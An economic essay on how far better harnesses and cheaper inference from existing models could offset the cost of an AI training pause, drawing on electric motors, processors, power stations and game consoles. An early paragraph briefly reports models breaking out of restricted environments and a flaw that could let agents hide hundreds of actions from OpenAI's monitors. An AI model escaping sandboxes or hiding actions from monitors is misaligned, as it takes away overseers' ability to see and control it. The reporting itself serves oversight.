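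How much this matters depends on how close existing models are to being dangerous. In the draft's notes, Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They added that governments would have to control inference as well as training if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running. That judgement is more than a year old, and newer models have broken out of restricted environments. This strengthens the case for monitoring how the strongest models use tools, but it is not a good reason to license every harness.

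OpenAI already does some of this monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring covers all use of GPT-6 Astra with tools and uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. In the earlier example of a $40 task with a better harness, a 20% increase would raise the cost of inference from $4.00 to $4.80 and cut the net gain from $2.00 to $1.20. Most worthwhile tasks would still justify the higher cost.

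But monitoring can fail. OpenAI's rules require staff to pause a run if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert. In the September incident, according to Business Standard, staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The Straits Times reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

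This kind of monitoring also requires control over where the model runs. OpenAI can monitor Astra because the weights stay on servers it controls. A government could require large cloud providers to watch for dangerous use of open models, but that requirement would miss anyone running a model on a few chips of their own.

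## Technologies that gained value after their core stopped improving

Experiments on AI harnesses last weeks or months, so they can't show how much value existing models would gain over a pause of several years. Older technologies have much longer records, and in some cases a central component stopped improving in an important respect while people kept finding better uses for it.

### Two sources of growth

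A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, the electric motor or the computer chip, has three characteristics, according to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1992; journal version 1995). Many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it has "innovational complementarities" with those sectors, meaning that a better core technology makes their research more profitable, and progress there makes improving the core technology more profitable. For example, a faster microprocessor gives computer makers a reason to design better computers. Better computers sell more microprocessors, which gives the chip maker a reason to develop the next one.

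In their model, z is the quality of the core and T is the level of an application's own technology. The two are complements if raising one increases the benefit of raising the other. If V is the application's value, then

∂²V ÷ ∂z∂T > 0

Suppose the value is z × T, and z and T both start at 1. Doubling z, the quality of the core, raises the value from 1 to 2, and so does doubling T. Doubling both raises it to 4. Of that gain of 3, each improvement contributes 1 by itself, and the remaining 1 comes from having both. If the core stops improving, the gain is only the 1 that the application contributes by itself.

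A frozen core also makes fewer inventions worth their cost. If doubling T costs 1.5 and adds 1 with the old core but 2 with the better core, it is worthwhile only with the better core. In this model, applications therefore keep improving after the core stops, but only until the next improvement costs more than it adds. How long they keep improving depends on how far they had fallen behind the core.

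The inventions that make a core technology useful may lag far behind it. Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models an economy in which each new core brings benefits only after people have developed enough compatible inventions. Output grows slowly or even falls in the first phase, then grows strongly in the second. If a core stopped improving during the first phase, most of its benefits would still be to come.

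### Why electric motors took decades to pay off

Electric motors are the best-known example of such a delay. Public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but at the turn of the century motors still supplied less than 5% of the installed horsepower in US manufacturing. By 1930 they supplied more than 80%, according to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described what happened in between. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy, but the factory worked much as before.

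The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done, use lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But a factory owner with a sound building and working shafts had little reason to rebuild. The change became widespread only in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations. David calculated that the growth in motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in US manufacturing productivity in that decade.

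A company that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures is like a factory with one large motor. The company could probably gain more from the same model by redesigning the work.

However, electric motors kept improving during this period. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg report that power got steadily cheaper and motors more efficient throughout the first three decades of the century. They also note that replacing manual work with machines was often uneconomical until the power source had become much cheaper. The history of the motor therefore shows how long it can take to reorganise work around a new technology, but we can't infer from it how much factories would have gained with only the motors of 1900.

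### Computing after clock speeds stalled

Computer processors are a closer example of a technology whose core stopped improving. A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps the processor takes per second. For decades, smaller transistors needed less voltage, so designers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of this trend to 2007 and gives two physical reasons. Engineers struggled to reduce the voltage below 1 volt, and an insulating layer in the transistor leaked a lot of current once it was less than seven atoms thick.

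Programmers relied on faster chips for so long that they left much room to improve their software. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) explains that when processor performance doubled every 18 months, adding features often mattered much more than making a program efficient. *Parallel Architecture Hardware and General Purpose Operating System Co-design* (2018) quotes "May's Law", an unproven claim that software efficiency halves every 18 months, cancelling out the progress in hardware.

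*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this waste with a program that multiplies two grids of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, which takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. Mytton's *Paper notes* reports that translating the program from Python to C, a faster language, made it 47 times as fast, and that the fully optimised version was 62,806 times as fast as the Python original. MIT lecture notes give the individual steps for a separate run of the same example.

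| Version | Running time | Speed relative to Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 seconds (5.8 hours) | 1 |
| C | 1,156 seconds | 18 |
| Better order of memory access and compiler settings | 54.6 seconds | 385 |
| Work shared among all of the machine's cores | 3.04 seconds | 6,921 |
| Work divided to make better use of fast memory | 1.30 seconds | 16,197 |
| Instructions that process several numbers at once | 0.39 seconds | 53,292 |
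| Intel's ready-made library, for comparison | 0.41 seconds | 51,497 |

The hardware stayed the same throughout, but it was much better than any available when clock speeds stalled. Transistors had kept shrinking, and chip makers used the extra ones to put more cores, or separate processors, on each chip and to add instructions that process more numbers at once. These two features account for a factor of about 60 in the table. The other steps account for about 900, which is closer to what software alone could have gained on a single processor of the mid-2000s.

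Few programs have this much room for improvement. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) calls a similar test a problem that Python is "completely unsuited for" and says it is likely to give very exaggerated results. As with AI harnesses, the improvement depends heavily on the starting point. The last row of the table shows that anyone who used Intel's library already had nearly the full gain. The fastest version reached about 42% of the machine's theoretical maximum, so even perfect software could make it only 2.4 times faster.

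Ordinary programs may still waste a lot of computing power because programmers often adapt existing software to a new task instead of writing a program specifically for it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Software engineering can save us from the end of Moore's Law*, Leiserson and two of his co-authors give the example of using a program that understands many words to recognise only "yes" and "no". If each such shortcut is 80% efficient, a program built from 20 layers of them is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, efficient. Rewriting the program to remove the layers would make it almost 90 times as fast.

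Processor performance kept improving after clock speeds stalled, but much more slowly. According to John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture*, the performance of a single processor grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011, 12% until 2015 and about 3.5% after that. Neural network training and other programs that could use many cores, or specialised chips such as graphics processors, gained much more.

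Leiserson and colleagues expected future gains from software, algorithms and chip design to be substantial but irregular, with diminishing returns. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* adds that speedups may be dramatic at first, with smaller improvements later taking a lot of effort. Automated searches for better AI harnesses have often shown the same pattern.

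### Power stations since 1960

Coal, oil and many gas power stations burn fuel to make steam, which turns a turbine. Thermal efficiency is the share of the fuel's heat that becomes electricity. Statistics from the US Energy Information Administration imply that the average thermal efficiency of American fossil-fuel steam plants rose from about 24% in 1950 to 32% in 1960, but only to 33% by 1990.

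Hotter steam at higher pressure makes a power plant more efficient, but it also weakens and corrodes the metal. Richard Hirsh's *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989) describes how utilities tried higher temperatures and pressures around 1960, then went back to lower ones because the plants needed expensive alloys and broke down too often. The limit was therefore partly economic, since engineers could build a more efficient plant but the fuel it saved didn't justify the cost.

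Electricity use kept growing. About one in eight American homes had air conditioning in 1960, and more than half had it by 1980. The table gives total US electricity generation, which includes hydroelectric and nuclear power.

| Year | Generation (billion kWh) | Average annual growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 334 | – |
| 1960 | 759 | 8.6% |
| 1970 | 1,535 | 7.3% |
| 1990 | 3,038 | 3.5% |

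Growth slowed only a little in the decade after efficiency levelled off. Utilities were still cutting costs by building larger plants, and fuel was cheap. Growth then fell by half. The oil crises of the 1970s and slower economic growth explain much of the drop, but stalled efficiency also contributed because utilities could no longer offset higher fuel prices by burning less fuel per kilowatt-hour.

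These figures measure how much electricity people used, which is an imperfect guide to its value. A more efficient refrigerator gives its owner the same benefit with less electricity, so some useful inventions lowered the total. Population growth raised the total without any new invention. Still, people found valuable new uses for electricity for at least 30 years after steam plants plateaued.

### Game consoles

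Console makers deliberately keep a console's processor and memory essentially unchanged for several years so that every game works on every machine they have sold. Developers can therefore improve their games only by using the same hardware better.

The Atari Video Computer System of 1977 had 128 bytes of working memory. Nick Montfort and Ian Bogost's *Racing the Beam* (2009) recounts that Atari designed it mainly for simple games such as *Pong*. In 1982, David Crane's *Pitfall!* fit a jungle of 255 screens on a 4-kilobyte cartridge. Crane didn't have room to store the screens, so he wrote a short routine that calculated each screen's layout from the previous one. Early personal computers had similar limits. Course notes from MIT (2024) list the Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory and explain that many programs of the time would not fit on a machine without intense optimisation.

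Atari's hardware was not completely fixed, because a cartridge could contain extra hardware as well as a program. Some later cartridges had more storage than the console could normally address, and *Pitfall II* (1984) included a chip that helped with graphics and music. Such a cartridge resembles a tool that a harness gives to a model, because both add an ability that the core lacks.

Sales give a rough idea of how long people keep finding games for a fixed console worth buying, though nobody has a good measure of how much the games improve. Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017 and replaced it in June 2025. According to Nintendo's annual results, sales of Switch games rose from about 64 million in the first full financial year to 235 million in the fifth, then fell to about 200 million in the seventh. Much of the rise came from more people owning a Switch, and the pandemic also increased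 demand. But some of the best-selling games came late, including *The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom* in 2023, which let players build working vehicles and machines on a console whose processor design dated from 2015.

By the time sales fell, most people who wanted a Switch had already bought one, and some developers had probably moved on to games for its successor, so the fall doesn't prove that developers had run out of ideas.

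### How far the comparison holds for AI

In all of these cases, part of the core went on improving.

| Core technology | What stopped | What went on improving |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, to 1930 | Nothing | Motor efficiency and the price of power |
| Processors | Clock speed | Number of transistors and cores, specialised chips |
| Steam power stations | Thermal efficiency | Size of plants, for about a decade |
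| Game consoles | Processor and working memory | Storage and extra chips in cartridges |
| AI models during a pause | The capability of the best models' weights | Cost of running them, and limited fine-tuning |

Commercial aircraft became more valuable even after they stopped getting faster. According to IEEE Spectrum, aircraft speed rose from 50 km/h for the Wright brothers in 1903 to about 1,000 km/h in the 1960s, then stagnated because flying faster uses too much energy. Airlines continued to buy planes that used less fuel per passenger, which made flying affordable to many more people.

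A fall in the price of running AI models could have a similar effect during a pause. In the model by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, more sectors adopt a core technology when its quality rises or its price falls. A training pause stops the rise in quality but not necessarily the fall in price. If a pause also froze chip design, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would, the price would stop falling sooner, and AI would stop improving more completely than any of the older technologies did.

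A legal cap on training also makes it harder to switch to a different core. When steam engines could no longer meet factories' needs, owners replaced them with electric motors. Programmers who needed more speed moved some of their work to graphics processors. Power companies eventually built plants that combine gas and steam turbines, the best of which turn about 60% of the fuel's heat into electricity. A training cap would rule out most such replacements for AI models, because it covers large training runs whatever method they use. Existing models would therefore probably stop gaining value sooner than the historical cases suggest.

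The choice of cases adds to this bias. Processors, power stations and consoles are familiar because people kept using them. A technology that stopped improving and lost its users is less likely to be chosen.

People also respond differently to a pause than to a physical limit, because they may expect the pause to end. Suppose a company could spend $100,000 to adapt its work to an existing model and save $40,000 a year. If the adaptation lasts five years, the company gains $100,000. If the pause ends after two years and a new model makes the adaptation useless, the company loses $20,000. A company worried about that loss might wait, even though the investment would pay off under a permanent stop.

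The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* observes that the constant doubling of computing power had weakened the incentive to experiment with other kinds of improvement. Today's AI developers release new models every few months, so companies already have a similar reason to wait for the next model rather than look for other improvements. A pause expected to last two years would weaken that reason, though less than a permanent stop would.

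The expected end of a pause also matters more for some investments than for others. A harness designed around one model's weaknesses may become useless when a better model arrives. A well-organised document store or a reliable set of tests would probably still be useful and might become more valuable, just as a factory rebuilt for electric motors benefited when motors improved. Companies therefore have good reason to make these more durable investments even if they expect the pause to be short.

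A fixed and credible end date for a pause would help companies decide which investments to make. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that the difficulty of forecasting a core technology slows innovation in the sectors that use it. During a pause, companies would know which models they had to work with. But if governments could end the pause at any time, its length would be a new source of uncertainty. Developers of console games can plan more easily because they know the hardware will stay the same for years and usually learn about its successor in advance.

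AI may use up its easier improvements faster than older technologies did. Rebuilding factories took decades, while a coding agent can rewrite a harness in hours and a company can copy the result to all its users at once. But changing how a hospital or a law firm works still requires people to agree on new procedures, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. These changes could outlast a pause of several years.

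## How much of a pause's cost these gains could offset

During a pause, people would miss out on whatever stronger models would have done for them. They would also get more out of the models they already had, so a pause might cost less than it seems. That argument rests on four premises:

1. Models with fixed weights keep gaining value.
2. The gains continue for as long as the pause lasts.
3. The rules of the pause permit them.
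4. They are large compared with what new models would have brought.

### Whether the gains continue and stay legal

Many measured gains from fixed models come from repairing a poor harness or fitting a benchmark. Commercial products already include most of the repairs, and a gain that exists only on a benchmark doesn't help users. These are reasons to doubt that fixed models will keep gaining value, but they are strongest for coding, where engineers have worked hardest. A small insurer may still use a model through a plain chat window that can't access the company's records, so even simple retrieval would help. Serving costs can also fall for users whose harness is already good.

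The gains may run out before the pause ends. Automated searches often stop finding better harnesses after a few rounds, and a company can move its routine work to a smaller model only once. Some gains would continue as models were put to new kinds of work and as workplaces reorganised around them. Reorganising takes much longer than improving a harness, and factories were also slow to reorganise around electric motors. Existing models could therefore still be gaining value after ten years, but they would probably gain much less in the tenth year than in the first.

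The rules of a pause would depend partly on why governments imposed it. If existing models had caused serious harm, governments would probably restrict their use too. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is more permissive, and would require no approval for ordinary work on prompts, retrieval and tools. It aims to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications", so a harness that made an existing model dangerous might lose that protection. The draft's restrictions on chip design would also cut off one of the more dependable gains, the falling cost of computation.

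For a pause of a year or two, none of these objections is decisive. It is harder to show that the gains are large compared with what new models would have brought.

### A rough estimate

The offset is the share of the forgone gains that improvements to existing models replace:

offset = gain from permitted channels ÷ gain that continued training would have brought

One way to put both gains in the same unit is to ask how long continued training would have taken to bring the same improvement. Suppose that developers' training compute grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms are worth another threefold. Together they are worth 15 times as much training compute each year. If improvements to existing models bring a one-time gain worth G times the training compute, then

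months of progress replaced = 12 × log G ÷ log 15

For the typical gains of 5 to 20 in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, that is about 7 to 13 months.

The threefold rate for algorithms may be too low, so the table also includes the tenfold rate guessed by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and both ends of the range he considers likely.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Total per year, with fivefold compute growth | A gain of 5 equals | A gain of 20 equals |
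|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 8.4 months | 15.6 months |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 7.1 months | 13.3 months |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 4.9 months | 9.2 months |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 3.5 months | 6.5 months |

For a one-year pause, the threefold rate gives an offset of 59% to 111%, and the tenfold rate gives 41% to 77%.

These figures may be too high because training already includes many of the surveyed techniques. If a current model could gain only the factor of 1.38 that *TasteVal* measured on research work, the gain would equal about six weeks of progress at the 15-fold rate. The calculation also treats gains on particular tasks as general.

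On the other hand, benchmark scores miss some of the value. A score stays the same when a model becomes cheaper to run, or when a company finds a use for it that no benchmark covers. The range of 5 to 20 is also for techniques used one at a time, and people can combine them.

Continued training might also have brought less improvement than the calculation assumes. Ho notes that models had recently improved over a year without much growth in training compute. If compute stopped growing and software alone brought a tenfold improvement each year, a 5- to 20-fold gain would equal 8 to 16 months of progress.

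### Why a better harness replaces only part of its gain

An offset above 100% would mean that people were better off with the pause than without it. This result comes from mistakenly counting the harness gain only in the world with a pause. Without a pause, people would also have improved their harnesses and used them with the new models.

Take a company whose use of AI is worth $50,000 a year. A better harness would raise this to $60,000, and a new model in the old harness would raise it to $70,000. Dividing the harness's $10,000 by the new model's $20,000 gives an offset of 50%. But the company would have used the new model in the better harness too, so the pause costs it the difference between the two models in that harness. The corrected calculation is

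net offset = 1 − (gap between models in the better harness ÷ gap in the old harness)

The result depends on how the two improvements combine.

| How the improvements combine | Old model, better harness | New model, better harness | Cost of the pause | Net offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They simply add up | $60,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | 0% |
| They partly fix the same failures | $60,000 | $74,000 | $14,000 | 30% |
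| The new model gains more from the harness | $60,000 | $85,000 | $25,000 | −25% |

In the first case, the company is $10,000 better off than it was before the pause, but the pause still costs it $20,000. The harness lowers that cost only if it fixes failures that the new model would have fixed.

The chemistry test by Ye and colleagues shows such an overlap. A better harness added 25 points to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score, which had been 19 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's. If Sol stands for the new model that a pause would prevent, the simple offset is 25 ÷ 19, or 132%. But Sol's score rose too, so only 9 of DeepSeek's 25 points narrowed the gap, from 19 points to 10. The net offset is therefore 9 ÷ 19, or 47%.

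On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra led Sol by about 55 points in the Standard harness. With OpenAI's context management it led by about 60, even though Sol's score came from easier games. When an improvement widens the gap like this, people lose more by not having the newer model during a pause. Davidson and colleagues likewise note that chain of thought usually helps larger models more, and that many techniques work only once a model is large enough.

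Improvements that happen only because the pause frees engineers and chips to work on existing models can be counted as offsets to its cost without double counting. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a forecast of how a pause would affect the stock market, assumes that spending on training would fall by 90% and that cheaper computing would lead people to use existing models more.

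If only 9 of every 25 points of gain make up for what a pause would lose, as in the chemistry test, the estimate of 7 to 13 months shrinks to about 2.5 to 5 months. A single test is a weak basis for that fraction, and the ARC-AGI-3 result would make it negative. Some correction is still necessary, and it could easily remove more than half of the apparent offset.

### A one-year pause and a ten-year pause

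With that correction, existing models would offset about 20% to 40% of the cost of a one-year pause. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the range is 15% to 28%. In a ten-year pause, the same one-time gain would offset only 2% to 4% of the cost at the slower rate of improvement.

People would keep finding improvements during a ten-year pause, so assuming a one-time gain is too pessimistic. If each year brought half the gain of the year before, the total would approach twice the first year's gain. That would be about 5 to 10 months of progress, or 4% to 8% of the pause's length.

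Training also probably would not have continued at today's pace for a decade. Growing fivefold each year for ten years would multiply training compute by nearly 10 million, which nobody could afford at anything like current prices. If ten years of training would have brought only as much progress as three years at today's pace, the offset would be about 14% to 27%.

This method also treats every month of progress as equally valuable. If models became able to do whole jobs in the fifth year, months before and after that point would differ greatly in value. For a ten-year pause, uncertainty about what training would have achieved therefore matters more than uncertainty about harnesses.

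Cheaper computing would add to the gains. If the cost of a given amount of chip performance kept falling by 30% a year, running an existing model would cost about 97% less after ten years. Some of this saving is also double-counted, because new models would have run on the same cheaper chips.

The longer pause is more relevant to the proposal by Scher and colleagues, who want to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they say could take decades. Gains from existing models would offset little of the value lost during a pause that long, unless AI progress was about to slow down anyway.

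### Routine tasks and tasks out of reach

The offset also varies with the type of work. Tests that compare a weaker model in a better harness with a stronger model give a rough idea of how much it varies. The weaker model represents an existing model, and the stronger one represents a model that a pause would prevent. The figures come from experiments by Yang and colleagues on business work and by Kim and colleagues on the other tasks.

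| Task | Weaker model | Weaker model, better harness | Stronger model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine business work | 31.4% | 80.2% | 89.7% | 84% |
| Naming criminal charges, 1 attempt | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% | 276% |
| Naming criminal charges, 64 attempts | 53% | 56% | 60% | 43% |
| Hard research questions, 128 attempts | 70.7% | 70.7% to 73.2% | 78.1% | 0% to 34% |

The harness closed most of the gap on routine work, and it put the weaker model ahead when the model had one attempt at naming the charges. It closed much less of the gap on tests of whether the model could solve a task at all. All of these shares are probably too high because of double counting, since the stronger models kept their standard harnesses.

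If no existing model can do a task with any harness, the offset for that task is zero, however cheap inference becomes. But nobody can be certain in advance which tasks these are, as the very different results on the ARC-AGI-3 games TR87 and BP35 showed.

The offset for the whole economy depends on how much of the forgone value comes from each kind of task. If half came from tasks within reach, with a net offset of 40%, and half from tasks out of reach, with no offset, the total offset would be 20%. Nobody has measured these shares.

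Bayesian Investor has to guess a similar quantity, "training dependence", which is the share of AI's near-term economic value that requires new frontier training runs. In the forecast's scenario, a two-year pause from the start of 2028 slows AI progress to a fifth of its usual rate. The table shows how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would fall at first.

| Share of value that needs new training | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
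|---|---|
| 25% | 22.2% |
| 50% | 27.8% |
| 80% | 31.2% |

Existing models make little difference to this result. In the central case, AI revenue falls by 2% in the first year of the pause and grows by a third in the second, to $1.22 trillion, compared with $2.43 trillion without a pause. Revenue therefore grows by about $0.3 trillion over the two years instead of $1.5 trillion, an offset of about 19%. Some of the $0.3 trillion comes from the slow progress that the imagined pause still allows.

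The length of the pause also matters little in this forecast. The index falls by 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. Share prices depend on profits many years ahead, and the forecast assumes that regulation would halve the rate of progress after the pause. It is therefore a better measure of investors' fears than of users' losses during the pause. The author calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary".

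One claim is that progress in robotics would hardly slow during a pause, because existing AI is already almost intelligent enough for robots to transform the economy. If that is right, robots could become a large source of value during a pause. But training robots takes a lot of computing power, partly to generate practice data in simulation, so limits on chips or training runs could slow this work too.

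### OpenAI's pauses as an economic test

OpenAI's two brief pauses in 2026 might seem to offer real evidence, because the company's reported revenue rose over the same weeks.

The table shows annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Events |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | |
| Mid-August 2026 | Over $40 billion | OpenAI announces the first pause |
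| End of September 2026 | About $50 billion | GPT-6 is on sale, second pause under way |
| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Training has resumed, GPT-6.2 is on sale |

Taken at face value, the figures show that revenue rose by up to a quarter in about six weeks that included a pause, then stopped rising after training resumed. The reception of the models explains this better than the idea that training holds back sales. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that sales surged after the September launch of GPT-6, which users liked, while GPT-6.2 had a lacklustre debut. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 by the time it launched, so a brief pause could not stop people from buying it. A useful test of how a pause affects sales would need a pause long enough for developers to run out of finished models.

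The figures are also unreliable. The August figure of $40 billion comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). The September figure has better support, because OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, publicly said that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that investors estimated $70 billion for September because they had heard revenue was up 70% and applied this to August's $40 billion. If revenue did grow by 70% to reach $50 billion, it started from about $29 billion, so the August and September figures may not measure the same thing.

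Quarterly sales also have mixed causes. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits new models, large price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Price cuts and improvements to agents could continue during a pause, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the new models.

Some of OpenAI's gain may also have come at the expense of Anthropic, whose quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47% over the same period. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker compared with others. If customers move to whichever company has the best model, a successful launch increases that company's revenue by more than it increases the public's total benefit from AI. In a pause that covered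 every developer, no company could win customers this way, so one company's sales after a launch overstate what the public would lose.

### What advocates and critics say

Scher and colleagues do not claim that better use of existing models would make up for a halt. They concede that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they accept this because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Someone who shares that view would support a halt whether gains from existing models offset 5% or 50% of the losses. The size of the offset matters more to people who think the danger is smaller, and to governments that have to keep a pause popular. Bayesian Investor expects the economic damage to create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken a pause.

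Critics of a pause tend to focus on what future models could do. Some argue that a pause would delay medical advances and so harm billions of people alive today. Existing models could still help with medical research, but they would offset none of the loss from delaying treatments that only a stronger model could help discover.

The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that if AI becomes able to replace human labour, simple growth models predict that the economy will grow at least ten times as fast. Stopping AI would then mean giving up nearly all growth, so the essay compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880.

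Even very successful harnesses would offset little of a loss that large. Suppose the economy would grow by 2% a year without further AI gains and by 20% a year with AI that can replace workers. After ten years, it would be 22% larger in the first case and more than six times its original size in the second. If improvements to existing models raised growth from 2% to 4%, the economy would be 48% larger after ten years, which would offset about 5% of the loss.

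The comparison with 1880 is unfair in one respect, because public power stations had not yet opened in London or New York, while a pause today would leave people with AI models that already do useful work. The essay is still right that the loss would be enormous if further training would soon lead to AI that can replace most workers. But the same gains from existing models would offset a much larger share of the loss if further training would bring only gradual improvements to tools like today's.
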